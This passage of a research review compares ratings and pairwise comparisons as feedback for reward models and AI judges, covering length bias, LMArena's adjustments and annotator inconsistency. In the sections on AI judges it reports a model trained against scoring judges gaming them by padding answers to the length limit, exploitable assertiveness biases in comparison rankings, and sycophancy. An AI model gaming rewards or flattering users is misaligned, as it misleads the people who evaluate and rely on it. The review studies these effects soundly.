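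Hung and colleagues suspect that even this performance overstates the models' ability, because the models may have learned the published results in training. They chose cheaper models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger ones might do better. Xuan and colleagues had more success with simulated customers built from the comment histories of individual Reddit users, and report that these predicted the users' preferences with 88% accuracy. That figure covers only which option a person picks, and a simulation could predict most choices correctly while exaggerating or understating the weight the person gives to every attribute.

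### When the options are texts

In most of these experiments, people saw a list of attributes. Annotators instead read an answer, whose attributes are much harder to vary one at a time. A writer could lengthen the short oven answer with a conversion formula, which adds information; a tip about fan ovens, which may add an error; or repetition, which makes the prose worse. All three versions would differ from the original in more than length. Researchers who probe reward models with edited answers have the same difficulty.

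Language models can write the options with little effort, but they also introduce quirks. Brauner built a platform that turns a list of attributes into a short text or a picture. In a demonstration, 55 people in the United Kingdom chose between pictures of care robots that varied in size, style, means of movement and the room they stood in. Everyone who saw a given combination of attributes saw the same picture. If one robot looked friendlier than the rest in its picture, its appeal would be wrongly attributed to its size or its wheels, and adding participants wouldn't correct this. Brauner suggests generating several versions of each combination and assigning them at random, which would average out accidental quirks. This wouldn't help if the generator always links one attribute to another, for example by sounding more confident whenever it writes at length.

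Another limit is that an attribute's measured importance depends on the range of levels tested. In Brauner's results, size accounted for 41% of the total importance of the four attributes, a figure calculated from the gap between the best and worst level of each attribute. The figure would probably have been higher if the largest robot had been twice as big. Similarly, a weight for "length" means little unless the developer knows whether the long answers had 200 words or 2,000.

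A developer could avoid the problems of writing texts by describing answers in a table, with rows such as "factually correct: yes" and "length: 300 words", but the table would tell annotators which answers are correct, which they have to find out for themselves in a real text. Suppose annotators reading real texts notice an error only 40% of the time and otherwise judge by length. In the two kinds of pair from the main example, they would choose the accurate answer 73% and 52% of the time instead of 88% and 73%. The estimated weights would then be 0.52 for accuracy and 0.45 for length, even though annotators who know the facts care three times as much about accuracy as about length.

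Here, varying accuracy and length independently does separate their influences on the annotators' judgements. But an attribute's influence depends both on how much annotators value it and on how often they notice it. To estimate value and noticing separately, a developer could show all annotators the same texts but tell a random half of them which answers contain errors.

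## Experiments that judge the same material in both formats

Choice experiments show which attributes influence people's judgements within one format. To find out whether comparisons and ratings agree, researchers need judgements of the same material in both formats. Few researchers have collected such judgements, and in most of their studies the annotators, the items or something else also differed between the formats.

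### Crowdworkers who scored or compared

Shah and colleagues ran seven such experiments in 2014 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to type a number for every item or to choose which item in each pair had the higher number. To compare the formats, they converted the typed numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. They counted a tie as half an error.

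| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
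| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their percentages show how often workers disagreed with each other.

Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in ability. But the advantage was large only for some of the factual tasks. Workers who typed in distances put them in the right order only slightly more often than chance. The search and tagline tasks are the most like judging chatbot answers, because workers gave opinions. The advantage was 5 percentage points in the search task and 2 in the tagline task. With about 50 workers per format, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

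The times are for the whole task. Workers who compared items gave one response per pair, while those who scored them gave one per item, so part of the time saved probably came from giving fewer responses.

To see whether fewer errors per judgement also led to better estimates, Shah and colleagues drew five workers at random from each format, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times for three of the factual tasks. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 using comparisons and 0.09 using scores. Comparisons also halved the squared error for distances and reduced it slightly for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, the squared errors were almost equal (0.36 and 0.35).

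Before calculating these errors, the researchers rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which set a zero point and a unit that comparisons alone don't provide.

### Alpaca's answers, rated and compared

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known test with chatbot answers, using Alpaca-7B, an early open model that wrote fairly short answers. For 500 pairs of answers, four crowdworkers chose the better one or called them equal. Four other workers rated each of the 1,000 answers on its own, from 1 to 7. The instructions for both formats mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and workers were also invited to use their own judgement.

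The researchers combined three workers' judgements of each item and converted the ratings into verdicts by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Ratings: answer 1** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
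| **Ratings: answer 2** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons led to different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that about 60% of feedback data can yield contradictory preferences, depending on the format.

Calculations from the published table, which are not part of the paper's own analysis, give a more mixed picture. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. For another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is a milder disagreement. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

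However, much of the 40.6% agreement could arise by chance. If the verdicts in the two formats were unrelated but each format kept its overall share of ties and wins, they would still match on about 33% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.11. Outright reversals are uncommon, but the verdict in one format is a poor predictor of the verdict in the other.

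Many of the differences come from ties, which were more common with ratings (41%) than with comparisons (31%). A rater who gives two answers a 6 may still prefer one of them. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and many answers received the maximum of 7, so raters often had no higher score to give the better of two good answers. Combining ratings may have created more ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, answers with averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would count as equal.

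### Different formats or different people

Thirteen workers did the ratings and another thirteen did the comparisons, so format and annotator are confounded. Some of the disagreement would have appeared even if both groups had used the same format. Random error alone could produce the 66% agreement on winners. If each format picked the better answer 78% of the time, with independent errors, the two would agree on 0.78² + 0.22², or 66%, of those pairs.

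Bansal and colleagues did measure how well people agreed within the comparison format. They compared a fourth worker's judgment with the majority judgment of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%, so at first sight changing the format made no difference.

That conclusion is premature, because 63.1% is the agreement between two verdicts that each combine three workers' judgements, while 62.7% is the agreement between a combined verdict and one person's. Combining judgements removes some random error, so if ratings and comparisons measured the same thing equally well, agreement between the formats should have been higher than 62.7%. The shortfall could come from a real effect of the format or from noisier ratings. Both figures are also low, since unrelated verdicts with the totals in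 the table would agree 56% of the time.

The researchers repeated the analysis with different sets of three workers and found that the disagreement rate varied by only 1.6 percentage points. But any two sets of three drawn from the same four people share at least two members, so this doesn't show how much two separate groups would differ. A fairer test, which the existing data allow, would split the four raters of each answer into two pairs and measure how often the pairs disagree. Comparing that rate with how often two raters disagree with two comparers would show how much disagreement the change of format adds.

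Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which people saw both answers and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings and the separate ratings gave different verdicts for 58% of 500 pairs. Since people gave ratings in both formats, seeing a second answer may have changed their judgements. The difference could also be ordinary noise, since it isn't known how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

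Ratings of the two answers differed more in pairs where the formats agreed than in pairs where they disagreed. This would be expected whether noise or the format caused the disagreements, because either can easily change the judgement on a close pair. To look for a cause, the researchers asked some workers to explain their judgements, and concluded that raters favoured dense answers while people who compared answers favoured accurate ones. In the example they discuss, though, the people comparing chose the denser answer and found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The explanations are too few and too inconsistent to establish which attributes each format favours.

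Length doesn't explain the disagreement either. Winning and losing answers both averaged 49.5 words in the human comparisons, and ratings didn't rise with length. But these answers were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a preference for length appears only in longer answers.

### Newer studies with people

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same eight people work in both formats. They rated how well ten captions described their images, from 1 to 5. They also chose the better match in each of twenty pairs, ten with different images and ten with two captions for the same image.

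| | Rating one caption | Comparing, different images | Comparing, same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two participants | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average time per question | 10.2 s | 9.5 s | 9.5 s |

The middle column is misleading because the items differed between the tasks. Judging by the captions' scores in the original dataset, the two options in that column were 2.6 points apart on average, compared with 1.4 points between captions in the rating task, so participants had easier decisions to make. The same-image task is a fairer test because its options were only 1.2 points apart, and agreement was still higher than with ratings. The researchers had also left out pairs of captions that a participant rated equally, which probably removed some hard cases and raised agreement for the ratings.

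Even so, eight people answering ten questions is a very small sample. Only four of the 80 votes in the same-image task went against the majority, and two more dissenting votes on other questions would have lowered the agreement to 85%, the same as for ratings.

The time difference was not significant, and half the participants took longer to compare two captions for an image than to rate one. But when comparing, participants read twice as many captions in about the same time. Minni and colleagues expect comparisons to save more time when the decision itself is harder. They cite a study of paintings in which people took 27 seconds to rate and 10 seconds to compare.

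*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar pattern in aesthetic judgements. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. If each item appeared in several pairs but received only one rating per person, the comparisons' higher correlations would come partly from having more judgements of each item.

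The annotators also used the rating scale differently. One gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%. They varied less in comparisons, where the share of pairs they called ties ranged from 0% to 26%. Every annotator picked option A more than half the time, and one did so in 70% of cases, so they favored that position unless the better items happened to appear there more often.

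A rating can consist of scores on several criteria instead of one overall number. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators either compare outputs or score them against rubrics, which were lists of criteria written by experts. The researchers had created the outputs at different quality levels, such as "excellent" and "good", so they knew the intended order. Comparisons recovered this order better and took less time. On a single criterion, two outputs from different quality levels received the same score about three-quarters of the time. This result is evidence against these particular rubrics, and other criteria might have separated the outputs better.

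Annotators may have preferred some outputs because they were longer. To check this, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output in 300 more pairs to reverse which output was longer, and had returning annotators judge the pairs. The new outputs may have differed in more than length, as edited texts in choice experiments may.

Rubrics can nevertheless produce much more agreement than overall ratings. In *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), licensed therapists judged notes about therapy sessions, some written by other therapists and some by language models. When two therapists rated the same note from 1 to 5 for completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to the session, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only between 0.08 and 0.18. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.62 when therapists instead checked which required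 elements a note contained, which sentences it needed, and whether the transcript supported each sentence. Part of the gap may arise because many overall ratings were close to 5, which leaves little variation for two raters to agree on.

More importantly, the two methods gave different results on which notes were more faithful. On the five-point scale, notes by two language models averaged 4.7 and 4.9, while the therapists' notes averaged 4.4. On the sentence-by-sentence check, the therapists' notes scored higher, with 87 out of 100 compared with 69 and 72 for the models' notes. The AI notes resemble the earlier example of a well-presented oven answer that gives the wrong temperature. Therapists found the errors without seeing a second note because the task made them check each sentence. The study didn't include comparisons, so it can't show whether a second note would have helped as much.

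### Planted distractions and AI judges

AI judges can evaluate thousands of edited answers at little cost, so researchers can easily add an irrelevant feature and see how the judgments change. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested three such features: an assertive tone, wordy and complicated language, and flattery. The judges were four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. They either compared two answers, in both orders and with a tie option, or scored one answer from 1 to 7.

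In one experiment, each prompt contained a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The researchers told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed these instructions. They then presented pairs of answers that followed all three but differed in one of the planted features, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases.

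The researchers also made the worse answer more assertive. Before this change, the judges usually identified the answer that followed the instructions in both formats. Afterward, the larger judges were much less accurate in comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but their accuracy with scores hardly changed. This is the strongest part of the evidence because a program had established which answer was better.

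The best-known figures come from a second dataset, MT-Bench, which contains answers by six language models to open-ended questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer, and repeated the judgment. On average, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly and 9% of the time when it scored each separately.

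Those flips are harder to interpret. On open-ended questions, a more confident or polite answer may be better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which did the rewriting, was also much stronger than some of the models that wrote the original answers. The researchers told it to keep the factual content, including errors, but it may still have made the text clearer. The flip rate in comparisons was almost the same for assertiveness (35.5%), wordiness (35.2%) and flattery (34.9%), as we would expect if much of the effect came from the rewriting itself. Researchers could measure that effect with a neutral rewrite that adds none of the three features.

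According to Tripathi and colleagues, the formats differ because a comparison draws attention to tone. When two answers are equally good, only tone distinguishes them, so a judge comparing them magnifies the difference in tone. A judge scoring a single answer has no such contrast and can assess it against the stated criterion. They also show that developers could exploit this. Making the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive raised the models sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but much less in one based on scores.

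Comparisons can also contradict one another. In separate tests on the UltraFeedback dataset, Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 11% of cases for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. Replacing a third answer with a different one reversed the preference between the first two in 7–17% of cases, depending on the judge and the order of the answers. No single set of utilities fits such judgements. Giving each answer a fixed score always produces a consistent order, though not necessarily a correct one.

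### Scores that hide small differences

A judge could be equally biased in both formats and still produce fewer flips with scores. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to a judge's opinion of an answer. Of two otherwise equal answers, the assertive one would then win a comparison. But if the judge values them at 5.1 and 5.4 and rounds to whole numbers, both score 5 and the scores don't show the bias. The scores tied exactly in about nine cases out of ten, which suggests that this kind of rounding occurred. It would also hide a real improvement of 0.3 points.

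*ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. An AI judge gave the higher score to the version that people preferred in 72% of the 2,990 cases where people had a preference. It did so in only 47% of the 306 cases where the scores were less than 2 points apart, which is no better than chance. People may also have been inconsistent about such close pairs, which would explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer choosing between outputs with such close scores would learn almost nothing from the scores about which one people prefer.

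A model can also learn to exploit scores when it trains on them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small language model with five AI judges, each of which scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The resulting models scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst results was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

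Several of the trained models also became very wordy. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. On a test that cut answers off at about that length, this model scored lower than the untrained one. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, a length penalty kept the trained model's answers short without lowering its score. Rating answers separately therefore doesn't protect against irrelevant features, since training can turn a small preference for length into a large change in behaviour. The experiment had no version trained on comparisons, so it doesn't show which format is easier to exploit.

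*FairJudge* (2026) tries to remove the disagreement by rewarding an AI judge during training when its scores and comparisons match. This makes the judge more consistent, but its scores and comparisons can also match because they share a bias. Checking the judge against known errors, as in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting experiment, would show whether it had also become more accurate.

A judge may disagree with itself even when the format stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore proposes repeating each comparison and each score under fixed conditions. Researchers could then separate this inconsistency from differences between the formats, something that was impossible in the human study of Alpaca's answers.

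### Why AI judges say little about people

Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge Alpaca's answers, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, almost the same rate as for people. The similar rates don't show that people and GPT-3.5 had a common problem, because a tie in the comparisons meant something different for each. People could say that two answers were equal, whereas GPT-3.5 had to choose one. The researchers asked it twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie when its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs.

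Many of the causes that psychologists give for human preference reversals also don't apply to AI judges. An AI judge normally starts afresh with every prompt, so earlier answers and tiredness don't affect its verdicts. It can read a long answer without skimming, and its use of a seven-point scale comes from its training instead of experience as a reader. Results also vary between AI judges. The disagreement rate was 50% in Bansal and colleagues' smaller test with GPT-4.

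Tripathi and colleagues' results are therefore relevant to developers who use similar models as annotators, but they only suggest a hypothesis about human annotators. Earlier research that Tripathi and colleagues cite found that people sometimes favour assertive answers, but not whether ratings would reduce this preference. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to rate or compare the same edited answers, with neutral rewrites as a control. They would also need enough people in each format to measure how often two groups doing the same task disagree.

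## Analyses of released preference datasets

Experiments that vary the annotation format are small, but some released datasets contain tens of thousands of human judgements. The answers in these datasets differ in many ways at once, and unlike the options in a choice experiment, they were not designed so that their attributes vary independently. Analysts measure the differences and use regression to estimate which ones are associated with more favourable judgements.

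### How the regressions work

Suppose one participant rates three answers to a prompt at 90, 80 and 70, and a stricter participant rates three answers to a harder prompt at 50, 40 and 30. Comparing all six ratings directly would confuse the effect of an answer's length with differences in the raters' generosity and the prompts' difficulty. Analysts avoid this by giving each conversation its own constant, which is equivalent to subtracting the conversation's average. Both sets of ratings then become 10, 0 and −10.

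Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used this method on the PRISM dataset. Their model is

rating = conversation constant + w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + model effect + position effect + error

Here x₁, x₂, … are measured features of an answer, such as its length, and w₁, w₂, … are their weights. The model effect is how much people like answers from a particular language model on average, and the position effect accounts for where the answer appeared on the screen.

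For comparisons, analysts use the differences between the two answers:

log-odds of choosing A over B = w₁ · (difference in x₁) + w₂ · (difference in x₂) + …

This is the same model as in choice experiments, and the constants for the prompt and the annotator cancel.

In both cases, a weight is an association. It shows how much better people judged answers with more of a feature when the other measured features were equal, but unmeasured features may still have differed. If people like useful examples, and longer answers contain more of them, a regression that doesn't include a measure of examples will attribute their effect to length. A developer who then made answers longer by adding repetition would not make people like them more.

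### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants had rated from 1 to 100. Participants could see the competing answers, so these ratings come from joint evaluation.

The researchers computed 12 features from each text. Seven were rough measures of attributes that PRISM's survey had asked about, such as a count of cautionary phrases to represent safety. The survey hadn't mentioned the other five, which included length. The table shows some of the weights. One standard deviation is how much answers to the same prompt typically differ on that feature.

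| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off, repetitive or garbled) | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, but length alone determined few ratings. The median gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points, about nine times the length weight. Which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared explained 20% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and the 12 features together explained another 6%.

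In later turns, participants rated two answers by the same model. Longer answers still tended to get higher ratings, but the weight on length was only 1.84. Some of the larger weight in the opening turn may therefore come from differences between models that correlate with length on particular prompts, which an average model effect doesn't remove.

The weight also depended on the conversation. It was 1.7 points higher when participants discussed a controversial topic than when they talked about whatever they liked, and it rose with the length of the prompt. A single correction for length would therefore be too large in some conversations and too small in others.

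### Length as a cue

After each conversation, participants scored their top-rated opening answer on seven attributes. Answers that were longer than the alternatives scored higher for being "factual and informative". The standardised association was 0.09, or 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used the answer's own length instead of its relative length. Both associations are modest, but no other measured feature had a stronger one with this attribute. The number of figures and names per 100 words, a measure the researchers had designed to represent the attribute, had almost no association with it.

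Longer answers may only look better researched, in which case length is a bias. But length may also be a reasonable cue, because the median answer had only 57 words and another sentence could easily have added something useful. The survey item combined informativeness and accuracy, and an answer can be more informative without being more accurate. The designed measure also counts facts per 100 words, so an answer that is twice as long as another with the same density contains twice as many figures and names. The length weight therefore partly measures the amount of information.

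To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check the facts in each answer without seeing the ratings. If longer answers contained more correct and relevant information, part of the 5.56 points would reflect a preference that developers want a reward model to learn. The other part would reflect preferences they don't want it to learn, such as favoring the well-presented oven answer despite its wrong temperature.

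### What people say they want and what they reward

Before chatting, PRISM participants rated how important each attribute was to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who rated an attribute as more important also rewarded it more. They measured each attribute in three ways. The table shows the average increase in an attribute's weight when a participant's relative priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

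| How the researchers measured the attribute | Average rise in its weight |
|---|---|
| The feature designed to represent it, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| A mix of all 12 features, chosen to predict how participants perceived the attribute | 0.33 |
| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The last row means, for example, that people who put factuality first gave relatively higher ratings to answers from models that other people had found factual, without having seen those people's opinions. When the researchers paired each priority with the perceived profile of a different attribute, the average rise was close to zero (−0.06), so a general liking for good models alone doesn't explain the result.

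The 0.00 in the first row is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because a count of cautionary phrases had no association with how safe people thought an answer was. Someone who cares about safety therefore has little reason to reward the phrases. However, the profiles are averages over many people and describe a whole model rather than the answer being rated, so some of their advantage may come from averaging out noise. The models' scores on different attributes were also highly correlated (0.92 on average), which makes it hard to tell which attribute a participant rewarded.

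Specific requests predicted how much someone valued length better than general priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Their relative priorities for the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about that weight. The search program found only about a fifth of such requests in the written feedback, so a better program might produce a different estimate.

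Participants also differed from each other in a stable way. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, but the data can't show which ones. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the correlation between the estimates averaged only 0.02. Participants had a median of six conversations, and a simulation with real differences of the estimated size gave correlations almost as low.

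Developers may gain little from using personal information about raters. A model that ignored who was rating put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding each person's requests from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information did better. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55 points. A more flexible model without personal information scored 1.11 points higher than the first model.

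Individual weights helped predict how high the ratings would be but didn't improve the predicted order. Some differences between annotators may therefore appear in ratings but be lost when a developer reduces the ratings to comparisons. These results come from short sessions with models from 2023, and personal information could be more useful with a longer history for each person.

### Agreement with the user in comparison data

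In an early analysis of comparisons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) looked for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They described each pair of answers in the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

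A regression on a short list of interpretable features correctly predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices that it hadn't been fitted to, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (72%). Similar accuracy doesn't show that the reward model used the same features.

Agreement with the user has the same ambiguity as length, because users are often right. Suppose users' stated beliefs are correct 80% of the time and annotators always choose the correct answer. When one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, annotators will choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, even though they give no weight to agreement. Including accuracy in the regression solves this only if the analyst can measure accuracy well.

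*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question in hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences in favour of validation were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. This supports a narrower claim than many readers took from the 2023 study: some comparison data reward unwarranted agreement, but annotators don't favour flattery everywhere.

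### Arena's adjusted rankings

Arena uses the same kind of regression to correct a ranking. A Bradley-Terry fit turns visitors' votes into a score for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that started the site, added terms to the fit for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and list items. A model's adjusted score estimates how it would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

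The adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie with OpenAI's latest GPT-4o for first place on hard prompts and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third.

Suppose model X writes longer answers than model Y and wins 62% of their contests, which is a score difference of 0.49. If votes across the site suggest that such a gap in length adds 0.40 to the difference, the adjusted difference is 0.09, and X's expected win rate falls to 52%. But if half of the 0.40 comes from useful information in the longer answers, only the other half should be removed, which leaves a difference of 0.29 and a win rate of 57%. The votes don't show which figure is right, since they don't measure usefulness separately.

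The method also requires answer length to vary within each model. If model X's answers were always twice as long as model Y's, and visitors saw no other models, length and quality would be completely confounded. Arena can separate them because it includes many models and each one's answers vary in length. The estimate still relies on length having about the same effect on visitors' preferences whichever model wrote the answer.

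LMArena, as the project was by then called, later added a control for sentiment, noting in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Each control covers only features that somebody has thought to count, so developers who want to climb the ranking can turn to features that aren't counted. By October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site also ranked models on images, web development and work as agents. Those rankings need their own controls, because counts of words and headings describe little of what makes a picture or a working website attractive.

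### Do ratings and comparisons share these confounds?

Length and formatting were associated with higher ratings in PRISM, and adjusting for them changed the order of models in Arena's comparisons. This is reasonable evidence that the confound remains when people give a number instead of making a choice. It isn't evidence about showing one answer at a time, because PRISM participants and Arena visitors both saw competing answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people rated each answer on its own, and the ratings didn't rise with length, but comparisons of the same short answers showed no preference for length either.

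Agreement with the user is harder to compare across the two kinds of data. The closest measures in PRISM were phrases such as "great question" and the similarity between an answer and the participant's self-description. An increase of one standard deviation in these measures was associated with ratings 0.09 and 0.83 points higher, respectively. Both associations were far smaller than the one for length, and the second disappeared in later turns. However, polite phrases are a poor measure of whether an answer endorses the user's opinion, so ratings may still reward agreement, as Sharma and colleagues found for comparisons.

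Preferences can also differ between datasets in the same format. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges describe about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public sources on 87 attributes. More verbose answers tended to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in PPE Best-of-K, although both datasets consist of comparisons. The 17 sources differ in their prompts and in whether people, AI systems or benchmark criteria determined the better answer, and either difference could reverse the preference for verbosity. Finding a preference for length in one set of ratings but not in one set of comparisons therefore would not show that the format caused the difference.

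### Annotations that may express no preference

These regressions assume that each judgement reflects something the annotator values. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argued that annotators often form preferences on the spot, also think that some annotations reflect no preference. They cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

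Asking the same person to rate something twice tests how consistent their ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those cases (20%). Two scores picked at random from the whole scale would differ by that much about 72% of the time, so most of these ratings contain information.

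The researchers then looked closely at the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They sorted them by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content:

| Classification | Cases | Example of scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
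| Failure of the task, such as inattention | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

The 57% figure describes only the 44 cases, all selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how many annotations overall express no preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could care about. The test matched the answers but not what else was on the screen. PRISM participants rated competing answers together, so someone might give a greeting 100 beside a garbled alternative and 10 beside a warmer one, which would be a consistent preference expressed on a relative scale.

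A second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the reactor while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

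This shows sensitivity to wording only if the prompts are equivalent, a judgment made by one researcher. Annotators as a group rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so many of them may have seen a difference in substance. For a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart.

### How filtering changed the harm labels

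The result that gets most attention is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It uses a different measure of inconsistency from the repeated and reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance for a random set of the annotator's ratings

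Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if the majority rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The more consistent annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the labels towards permissiveness, rather than adding random noise around a shared opinion.

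The measure has a serious weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100, and another rates them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 10 and 800. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator scores 0.01 and the second 0.80. Yet the second may be distinguishing carefully between a request for a helpline and a request for a method, and might give the same ratings a month later. The first annotator also has the higher average rating, so some of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the formula.

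Filtering on this measure shows that the choice of annotators can change the labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Repeating the simulation with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts change just because a panel of five is small.

### Inconsistency and ambivalence

An annotator who gives the same answer two very different ratings may still have a preference. Someone who values both balance and directness might one day notice that the neutral reply about Kanye West is fair, and another day notice that it is evasive. Both ratings reflect things the person cares about, and their average would describe the person's view better than either rating alone. Excluding such annotators would leave only those with settled opinions, and the data would understate how difficult the question is.

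Cao and colleagues offer some indirect support for this interpretation. In 21 cases selected because AI judges disagreed about them, seven people agreed with each other on 93% of judgements about single attributes, such as which answer was more specific, but on only 58% of judgements about which answer was better. People can see the same qualities in two answers and weigh them differently. A single person might also weigh them differently on two occasions, although the study didn't test that.

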